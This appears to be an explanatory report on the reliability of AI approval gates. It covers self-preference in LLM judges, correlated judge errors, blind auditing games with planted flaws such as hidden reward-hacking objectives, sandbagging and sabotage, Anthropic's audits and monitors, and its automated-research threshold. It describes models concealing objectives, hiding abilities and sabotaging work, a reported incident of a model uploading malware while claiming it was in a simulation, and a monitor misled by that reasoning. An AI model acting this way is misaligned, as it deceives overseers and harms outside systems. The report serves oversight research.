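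The subtraction can also hide errors, because two kinds of mistake offset each other. Let a be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. Let m be how often it picks its own answer in those cases, and f how often it picks its own answer when that answer is worse. Then

bias = (1 − a)f − a(1 − m).

Suppose 70% of a judge's own answers are good (a), and it picks 90% of the good ones (m) and 40% of the bad ones (f). Wrongly picking bad answers adds 12 points to the share it picks, and wrongly rejecting good ones subtracts 7, so its bias is only 5 points. But it still passes 40% of its own bad answers, and this false-pass rate matters most at a gate.

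### The claim that models recognise their own text

The best-known early study is *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 wrote summaries of 2,000 news articles. Each model then compared its summaries with those by the other models and by people, and chose which was better and which was its own. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy.

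The models also tended to prefer their own summaries. When two models judged each other's work, the shares each awarded itself added up to more than 100%, so they could not both be right. Swapping the order of the two summaries also reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%. The researchers asked every question in both orders and averaged the results, which is now common practice.

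To test whether models prefer their own summaries because they recognise them, researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further on up to 500 articles to pick out their own summaries. Both models became more than 90% accurate, and the better a model recognised its own work, the more it preferred it. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship. The researchers also labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to preferring the summary labelled with their own name.

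The label test shows that these judges could respond to information about authorship, at least on some material. It doesn't show that they used such information when there were no labels. The same preferences may shape both what a model writes and what it approves. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation can't prove that recognition causes self-preference. They also had no independent measure of which summaries were better, and later researchers focused on this gap.

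### Tests with a right answer

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested eleven judges in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks whose answers a computer can check. The judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. To measure accuracy, the researchers kept only comparisons in which exactly one answer was correct, so that no judge could be choosing between two correct answers on style.

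Models that were better at a task were also better at judging answers to it, and strong models were usually right when they preferred their own answers. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was the correct one about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other answer was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time.

As with Energy Star, few approvals were mistakes because few answers were bad, but the false-pass rate was still high. Even if the judge had picked its own answer whenever that answer was right, the likelihood ratio of a pass would have been only about 1.16, close to the lenient judge's 1.11 in the earlier example.

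On maths and factual questions, the stronger models were more likely to pick their own answer when it was wrong. *Beyond the Surface* seems to contradict this, because it found less bias in larger models. It used open-ended tasks and took the majority verdict of three other models as the "gold" standard of quality. By this measure, Llama-3.1-70B overrated its own answers by 0.4 percentage points and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B by 21.6.

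Much of the conflict may come from how bias is measured. Suppose a strong model's answers are better in 95% of comparisons. As a judge, it picks its own answers 97% of the time when they are better and 86% of the time when they are worse. Its overall bias, the rate at which it picks its own answers minus the rate at which they are better, is about 1.5 points. Suppose a weak model's answers are better in only 40% of comparisons, and it picks them 80% of the time when they are better and 50% of the time when they are worse. Its overall bias is 22 points. The strong model is less biased overall because fewer of its answers are worse, but it wrongly picks a higher share of those.

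The gold standard is also too imprecise to measure small biases. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues compared the panel's verdicts with human verdicts on 100 pairs of answers. The panel and the human judges gave the stronger model similar win rates, 66% and 63%, but they agreed on only 74 of the pairs. Two judges choosing at random with those win rates would have agreed on about 54. A bias of 20 points is probably real, but one of two or three points could be the panel's error.

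### Favouritism or inability

A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which of two answers to it is right, and would then often pick the wrong one regardless of who wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating four earlier studies with an extra control. For each question on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, they found another model's answer that was also worse and had the judge compare it with the same reference. Only the difference between the two results counts as self-preference.

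Across 37,448 comparisons, the judges' preference for other models' failed answers accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference the earlier methods measured. Only about half of the results remained statistically significant.

| Judge and task | Preference for its own inferior answers | Preference for others' inferior answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
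| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4, summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

The percentages are averages of the probability the judge assigned to each answer, so they can't be compared directly with the 86% above. The maths result for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only 20 questions because the model got few maths questions wrong.

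The negative result for GPT-4 comes from a repeat of the 2024 summary study, and GPT-3.5's result was negative too. This is a serious problem for the original claim, but the repeat has a weakness because GPT-5, made by the same company, decided which summaries were inferior. If GPT-5 favours text from that company's models, the GPT-4 summaries it marked down may have been unusually poor, which would push the result towards the negative.

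The control affects the choice of remedy more than the level of risk. A judge that gives other models' wrong answers a 43% chance of being better is a weak approval gate, regardless of which model wrote the answers. Replacing it with a different model will help only if the new judge can answer the questions.

Pombal and colleagues reach a different conclusion about favouritism. They asked 12 judges whether answers met criteria that a program could check, including 5,685 tests of computer code. On the code tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed its own failures at 1.8 times the rate it passed failures from unrelated models. The ratio was 6 for gpt-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. These ratios don't show how high either rate was. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on these tests, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so it may have passed very few of the unrelated models' failures.

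A strong model fails mainly on hard problems, where mistakes are harder to spot, and this could inflate its ratio. The researchers therefore grouped the code by how often all 12 judges had assessed it correctly. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups.

This control is weaker than Roytburg and colleagues' in one respect, because it adjusts for how hard the code was for judges in general but not for whether this particular judge could solve the problem. GPT-5's own failures are all on problems it got wrong, while many of the other models' failures are on problems it could solve. Some of the remaining ratio may therefore again reflect GPT-5's inability to solve the problems. Researchers could test this by comparing GPT-5's verdicts on its own and other models' failed code for the same problems.

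### Pairs of equal quality

Yang and colleagues avoided the problem of bad answers by looking for pairs of answers that were about equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 other models to 100 questions, and a pair counted as equal if its average scores were within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged equal pairs that included its own answer. A choice counted only if the judge made the same one whichever answer came first.

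A judge that always decides firmly will pick its own answer more often than one that wavers, even if it has no bias. To correct for this, the researchers took the rate at which each judge firmly chose its own answer and subtracted the rate at which it firmly chose a given answer when both were by other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others and three were close to neutral.

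The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than the quarter-point that separates "equal" from "unequal" pairs, so some pairs labeled "equal" probably weren't. Random scoring errors would not produce a gap of 31 points, but part of the gap could be an error if both models systematically scored LongCat's answers too low.

A model's self-preference can vary with the test and the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own answers down in Yang and colleagues' test. In Pombal and colleagues' test, it was too generous to its own code but showed no clear bias on medical conversations or on following simple instructions. The bias can also be large enough to matter for rankings. On the medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than its general leniency would explain, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11.

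Together, the studies support a narrower claim than the one from 2024. Simple counts exaggerate self-preference, and on questions with a right answer, much of the measured preference comes from judges that can't answer the question. Some large models still prefer their own work on some tasks, but nobody has established that they do so because they recognise it. The newest models in these tests date from 2025, so a developer would have to test its current judge on the intended task.

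### Judges related to the models they judge

Using a different model as the judge doesn't remove the problem if the two models are related. Developers often train one model on another's answers, and the model that wrote those answers may later act as the judge. To test this, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained small "student" models, each on 30,000 answers from one of three larger models, and then had the larger models judge the students against each other.

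Their leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers, as a percentage of that average. Suppose each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does. The average is 50%, so the score is 20%. The table gives the results for students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
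|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect grew with the share of training answers that came from the teacher, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared. It was close to zero when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judged each other's students. Because the score only compares the two judges, this could mean either that neither was biased or that both had the same bias.

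When asked whether a text came from their student, the teachers did about as well as guessing. The texts did differ, since a small program trained for the purpose could tell the three teachers' students apart with 82% accuracy. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. At least part of the preference therefore seems to be a shared taste for a certain style, which doesn't depend on teachers recognising their students' work.

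Models can also be similar without one having taught the other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answers, including the same wrong ones, beyond what their accuracy would predict. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so that much agreement doesn't count as similarity.

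Nine judges marked answers by other models without seeing the correct solutions, and all nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The relationship held after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the models being marked, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model answered 51% of questions correctly and Qwen2.5-7B answered 41%.

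These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues could not make a model less similar to a judge without changing its ability. But shared blind spots would explain the correlations.

### What a second judge adds

An obvious safeguard is to require approval from two judges. Suppose each passes 20% of bad outputs. If their errors are independent, both pass a bad output 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, and each judge has a false-pass rate of q, the rate at which both pass is

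q² + ρq(1 − q).

If two judges each pass 20% of bad outputs and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both judges pass 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6%, of bad outputs. The second judge therefore passes 68% of the bad outputs that the first judge missed.

In the earlier example, where 10% of systems were unsafe, a pass from one careful judge left a 2.2% risk that the system was unsafe. Adding a second judge would reduce this risk to about 0.5% if the two judges' errors were independent, but only to about 1.5% if their errors correlated at 0.6. Requiring two passes also makes false fails more common, since either judge can reject a good system.

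A correlation of 0.6 is high but realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found correlations from 0.16 to 0.60 among nine language model judges, averaging 0.39. At that average, two judges would both pass about 10% of bad outputs. This assumes that false passes are as correlated as errors in general, which a developer would have to check.

The title refers to a standard formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the number is

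n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 2.6 here. All nine judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of the items, so no voting system could have caught those errors. Independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test.

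*SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product data for online shops, found that 21 combinations of model and instructions were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. If two judges each pass 20% of bad outputs, choosing them from different families instead of the same one lowers the share that both pass from about 12.5% to 9.4%. This helps, but the rate is still more than twice the 4% expected from independent judges.

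This advantage may shrink as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Better judges can still make a safer gate. If two judges each pass 5% of bad outputs and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, about 3% of bad outputs will get past both. If each judge passes 20% and the correlation is only 0.3, almost 9% will. But in the better pair, the second judge catches only about two in five of the bad outputs that the first one passes, compared with more than half in the weaker pair.

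### What reduces the bias

Researchers have tried several remedies. Their measures differ, so the sizes of the effects aren't directly comparable.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a judge from a different series than the teacher | Leakage fell from 23.6% to 2.8% | Li and colleagues |
| Take a majority vote of judges from five families | Less self-preference, with equal or better accuracy | Pombal and colleagues |
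| Compare answers separately on accuracy, logic and three other qualities | Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average in four models | Yang and colleagues |
| Rewrite both answers in the same style | Bias of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points | Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues |
| Adjust the judge's scores using human verdicts | Gap in error rates fell from 17.8 to 7.3 points | Li and colleagues |

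None of these methods eliminated the bias. Panels helped mainly when they included accurate judges, and the variety of model families mattered less. In Yang and colleagues' test, LongCat's bias fell by 70%, which raised the average, and the other three models improved much less. In Li and colleagues' test, which compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones, paraphrasing the answers slightly widened the gap in error rates.

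The evidence on having a judge reason before it decides is mixed. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning made judges less likely to pick their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues used a stricter control and found that the effect was inconsistent, with Qwen models tending to favour their own answers more when they reasoned first. Yang and colleagues also found that reasoning sometimes slightly increased the bias. A developer can't assume that reasoning will help a particular judge without testing it.

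Precise criteria reduce self-preference, which was much stronger in pairwise comparisons than with rubrics in Pombal and colleagues' study. But some judges approved their own failures too often even when the criterion was whether code passed a test. A developer can run the test there instead of asking a model to predict the result, and use the judge only for criteria that a program can't check.

Pombal and colleagues also reduced the bias by dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed. This may be reasonable for a benchmark, where the aim is a fair ranking, but at an approval gate it could remove a safety requirement just because the requirement is hard to judge.

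Developers can use human verdicts to correct a judge and to measure its false-pass rate. The sample people review has to include outputs that the judge approved, because people who review only its rejections never see a false pass. If bad outputs are rare, the developer can add planted failures. A judge would have to catch about 60 in a row to show that it passes fewer than 5% of such failures.

People also have to agree on which outputs are bad. Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark on which human raters agreed with each other only 81% to 82% of the time. If the human verdicts are wrong more often than the judge is, they can't show how good the judge is, even with a larger sample.

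## Auditors tested on deliberately flawed AI models

Human raters often disagree about which answers are bad, but researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to have a known flaw. In a blind auditing exercise, one team trains the model and another tries to find the flaw without knowing what it is. The model is a planted failure, like GAO's petrol-powered alarm clock, but it behaves normally most of the time and is much harder to spot.

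Developers run the same kind of investigation, called an alignment audit, on real models before release. They know what they tried to teach a model, but not everything it learned.

In the best-known exercise, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 a tendency towards reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the designers wanted. They also trained the model to conceal this tendency. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the tendency, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

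A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. For *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic therefore had AI agents play it many times. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The training data search and the interpretability tools, which an outsider who could only chat with the model would not have had, were key to winning. These rates may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop them.

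### Models that hide their abilities

The game had no harmless models, so it couldn't show how often auditors raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that did include some, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and two partners. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities during tests. A secret signal restored their full performance, which proved that they had the abilities. Sandbagging matters at an approval gate because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs.

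The team of three or four auditors spent up to 160 person-hours on a first round, in which they were not allowed to train the models. Training was allowed in a second round of 80 person-hours. To succeed, they had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagging model and at most 50% to each harmless one.

| Model | Truth | Auditors' estimate, first round | Auditors' estimate, second round |
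|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

In the first round, the auditors were right only about Oak, but they were most suspicious of its results on a test where it wasn't sandbagging. They said Cedar was the only one of the five models that should be deployed.

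The auditors had relied mainly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts. Cedar's wrong answers looked like the honest mistakes of a weaker model. The other team had given some of the harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to confuse the auditors. Detectors that read the models' internal activity flagged Cedar, but they also reacted to the odd habits, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

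Training was more effective. Training on a single correct worked example from a test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models on that test. This exposed Cedar in the second round, but the auditors ran out of time before trying it on Yew or on the one test where Oak was sandbagging. Later analysis suggests they would probably have judged both correctly. Harmless models sometimes improved with training too, so some false alarms would have been hard to avoid.

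A developer may not need to know which models are sandbagging. If a little training restores hidden abilities, the developer can train every model this way and then measure what it can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend this approach for now, but they caution that abilities hidden for other reasons may be harder to restore than those in their test models.

In the first round, the auditors cleared one of the two sandbagging models and none of the three harmless ones, so their approval was, if anything, a bad sign. In the second round they cleared one of each, so harmless models still passed at a lower rate than sandbagging ones, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.67. One team and five models are far too few to estimate these rates, but the results show that 240 hours of expert work don't guarantee an informative verdict.

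### Detection rates on 56 models

AuditBench allows larger tests. To build it, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two more to train the models not to disclose it, which produced 56 models.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any described the planted behaviour.

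| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and control over the format, such as writing the start of the model's answer | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same, with another AI model writing varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that alters internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

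The three most successful tools needed no access to the model's internal activity. Tools that used it helped on some models. For example, on one version of a model with planted scepticism about AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 14 with a tool that describes internal activity in words. But on the models least likely to confess their planted behaviour, the internal tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

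Extra information sometimes distracted the agent. When it had transcripts from the automated tester, it asked the model itself about a third as many questions. The transcripts helped it find models that agreed with users who were wrong (41 of 64 attempts, instead of 17), but it found models that withheld information to protect animals less often (37 attempts, instead of 60). The tool meant to make models more honest led some to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

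Internal tools were key to finding the reward-hacking objective but added little in AuditBench. One possible reason is that the agents in the earlier game could also search the training data. The AuditBench agent may also have been too weak to use its tools well. In two thirds of the attempts where it could have the model continue a plain text, it never did. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help. More access gives an auditor more ways to find a flaw, but the auditor has to know how to use them and when to believe the results. AISI's auditors also found this difficult.

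How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as the tools. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from documents describing them. It succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on the hardest group, which had learned the same behaviours from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

### What a pass from these auditors is worth

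In the earlier example, 10% of systems were unsafe and a release made sense only if the risk was below 5%. Suppose an auditor never raises a false alarm and misses 42% of flaws, the same share as the best tool in AuditBench. A pass then lowers the risk from 10% to about 4.5%, just enough to justify a release. With chat alone, the risk after a pass is 6.7%, and at the average detection rate for the hardest group it is 8%.

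These figures overstate how well the auditor would do in a real audit, because it had ten guesses, whereas a real auditor has to decide which suspicions are serious enough to stop a release. AuditBench also can't measure false alarms, because every model in it had a planted behaviour. AISI's auditors would have wrongly blocked all three harmless models in their first round.

Finding no flaws in a real model means little unless the same audit procedure is known to catch comparable flaws. UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7, two of Anthropic's models, spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It added that this doesn't prove they never would, because every model it tested could, when asked, reliably tell the test scenarios from real use. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass. Testing auditors on deliberately flawed models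 can measure this risk only if some of those models behave that way too.

### Anthropic's tests of its own audits

Anthropic has tested parts of its own auditing process several times. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but didn't train them to hide it. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each saboteur and each of two harmless models. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

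The automated agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always described the sabotage correctly, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts. The human auditor found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. If a gate had set a pass mark for the average score, a mark lenient enough to pass the two harmless models would also have passed two saboteurs, while one based on the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 would have failed all five models.

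Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published in April, summarises the company's exercises so far.

| Flawed models | Auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 with a concealed objective | Human teams | Found by three of four teams |
| Sonnet 3.5 with instructions to show one of ten odd behaviours | Automated | Seven of ten found |
| Four versions of Sonnet 4, trained by realistic variants of the normal process | Automated, then a brief human review | All four found |
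| Three overt saboteurs | Automated and human | All three found |
| A model that adds bugs to code only in certain conditions of extended use | Alignment audit | Missed |

Anthropic describes every exercise before the last as a successful detection, which is generous given that auditors missed three of ten behaviours in one of them. One of the three was deliberately poor research, which an auditor can mistake for a lack of ability. With only ten cases, the true miss rate could be from about 7% to 65%. Even catching all three saboteurs is consistent with a miss rate as high as 63%.

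The missed model came from an attempt to find a behaviour that would be hard for audits to detect. Anthropic says the conditions that trigger the behaviour are plausible in real use but don't occur in its current internal use. Anthropic's monitoring of models in use did catch the behaviour. Audits and monitoring can therefore each catch flaws the other misses, but monitoring catches a flaw only once the model is in use, after it has passed the gate.

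### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

The main objection to these exercises is that nobody knows whether planted flaws are as hard to find as those that arise in ordinary training.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that develop gradually over a long training process, which might leave fewer traces. Researchers usually plant flaws with a short, narrow course of extra training, which can leave clear traces in a model's internal activity. The saboteurs also sometimes stated their aims outright, which Treutlein and colleagues suspect was partly a side effect of their training.

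Other planted flaws are probably harder to find than natural ones. In AISI's exercise, the team that built the models was trying to fool the auditors. It also trained the sandbagging into the models directly, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing, where an auditor might have read it. Taylor and colleagues say flaws that arise by accident may be easier to detect. In the saboteur exercise, the harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, so the saboteurs stood out less than they would have in a real audit. Treutlein and colleagues say all three saboteurs would have been trivial to spot if they had been compared with models as well behaved as the released ones.

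The four versions of Sonnet 4 are the closest of these test models to natural cases, because their training resembled Anthropic's normal process. The automated audit rated all four as less aligned than their comparison models. But human reviewers also found concerning behaviour in all four comparison models, though less than in the test versions.

A flaw that nobody planted provides better evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The exercises were supposed to be offline, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library used by programmers, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the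 real internet.

Anthropic had seen milder forms of this behaviour, but its pre-release audit did not show that the problem was so severe. The company had never tested a model on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because the automated auditor was trying to provoke such actions. But the result suggests that the audit missed the severe behaviour because it never created these conditions, not because the behaviour was rare under them.

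For the same reason, the audit had missed the model that added bugs to code. Although that flaw was planted, the failure to detect it revealed a weakness in the audit.

Anthropic's tests were also not sensitive enough when the company chose between two versions of Mythos 5. One had received some extra training in respecting limits and accepting failure. Employees found the version without it more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers dropping the extra training a mistake that probably made the model's behaviour worse. Tests that can't distinguish a real decline from normal variation are a weak basis for an approval gate, even if they detect every sabotaging model.

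The monitor that Anthropic used to review its models' work would probably have missed the incident too. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. None of the exercises in the table would have revealed this weakness, since they tested the audit and not how the monitor responds when a model's reasoning has reached the conclusion that its environment is simulated.

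If an auditor catches overt saboteurs, a model that passes its audit is probably not one, but it may still behave badly in circumstances the auditor never tested.

### What developers report

Anthropic partly reports how well its audits detect planted flaws. The April update, part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy for managing the risks of its models, includes the failure as well as the successes. But its section on the exercises gives no overall detection rate and no minimum rate that the audit must reach. Anthropic also hadn't measured how well its check of training tasks worked, although it knew that some faulty tasks had got through.

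No minimum detection rate had been set, so missing the model had no fixed consequence. Anthropic called the result consistent with its view that an audit may miss behaviour that rarely appears during testing, and it rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Anthropic also concluded that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Given the missed model, such a broad conclusion is hard to support with the audit alone, but Anthropic also relied on its experience of using Mythos Preview internally.

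A more useful report would state, for each kind of flaw, how many models had it, how many of those the auditors caught, and how many harmless models they wrongly accused. It would also state how much time and access the auditors had, since an outside auditor may get less of both. An auditor would have to catch 60 flawed models in a row to show a miss rate below 5%. AuditBench has nearly that many, but they share only 14 behaviours, so they provide less evidence than unrelated models would.

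## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy sets a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, although the company has set no minimum detection rate for its alignment audits. In 2026 the company changed the threshold's wording, argued twice that its models fell short of it, and in November announced that it had met the threshold.

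AI could help build better AI, which would then help build still better AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes three dangers of this cycle. A country with a self-reinforcing lead in AI could gain a large advantage in war and surveillance, models with dangerous goals could exploit the research they carry out, and very fast progress could bring on many other AI risks at once. Anthropic's best guess is that automated research is the threat most likely to transform the world.

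### What counts as crossing the line

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version of the policy that took effect in July. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if the speed-up plausibly comes from AI doing research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

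Doubling progress takes much more than doubling what researchers get done. Suppose capabilities grow at a rate of c + s, where c comes from using more computing power and s from better methods. If c stays the same, doubling the total requires methods to improve at a rate of

2(c + s) − c = 2s + c.

This is three times the old rate of improvement in methods if computing power and methods used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times if computing power contributed half as much as methods. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so finding better methods two to three times as fast takes roughly four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI would now have to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive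 to double the pace of progress. Staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

Anthropic decides whether it has met the threshold. Before 2026, meeting it had fairly specific consequences. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company had to put the next level of safeguards in place before deploying a model that needed them. If a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, Anthropic also had to write a case that identified the main risks from a model with unintended goals and explained how it had reduced them.

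In the February report, Anthropic describes a milder consequence. If it becomes less confident that its models fall short of the threshold, its Risk Reports "will need to be made more comprehensive". It also hopes to strengthen its security and its tests for dangerous goals as models approach the threshold. It includes other safeguards in its recommendations for the whole industry. The threshold therefore works more as a warning than as an approval gate, and a company can cross it while the risk of a catastrophe is still low.

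### The February report and its staff survey

In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not fully automate research, and that this was enough to make the risk of a catastrophe from automated research very low. The company examined the first claim only for AI research, the field it understands best, and treated models' abilities there as an early sign of what they could do in other fields.

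| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard software problems from a public benchmark | Solved 21 of 45 on average |
| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near the maximum score on most tasks |
| Second internal set of AI research tasks | Scored 0.613, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought the model met the threshold, according to Anthropic |
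| Pace of improvement across models | Roughly steady over the past year, with low confidence |

The 0.6 limit was set in advance, but it rested on the task designer's judgment. Scoring above it meant only that this test could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, not that it could. When a test becomes inconclusive in this way, what happens next depends on the gate's default. Anthropic could have treated the AI research threshold as crossed until better evidence arrived, but it relied mainly on the survey instead.

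In the survey, Anthropic asked participants whether it could turn the model into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months by improving the software and tools around it. To get a more representative sample, the company included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. Some of their experience was with versions of the model before the final one.

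Staff thought the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and had too little knowledge of the organisation to set priorities. They also said it had "raw power" but lacked taste, and was poor at revising its plans in response to new information. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

### METR's objections in May

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent about seven weeks reviewing this part of the report. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published on 8 May, describes several problems with the survey.

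The lowest probability that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each thought there was a 45% chance would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it impossible. The answers could show that staff didn't expect the model to qualify, but concluding that the risk is "very low" requires a probability much smaller than 50%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

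Five of the 16 had initially given a more worrying answer. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify what they meant, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Even without pressure, checking only the worrying answers corrects mistakes in only one direction, because Anthropic would not have followed up with someone who misread the question and gave a reassuring answer.

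One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted them among the staff who did not think the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR called this a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented its evidence. The accurate result after the follow-up was 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer.

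The survey's wording also encouraged reassuring answers. Its opening line said the results would help decide whether Opus 4.6 needed stronger safeguards, and the key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR doubted that staff could judge the model accurately even with neutral wording, because people in its own randomised trials had estimated AI's effect on their work poorly.

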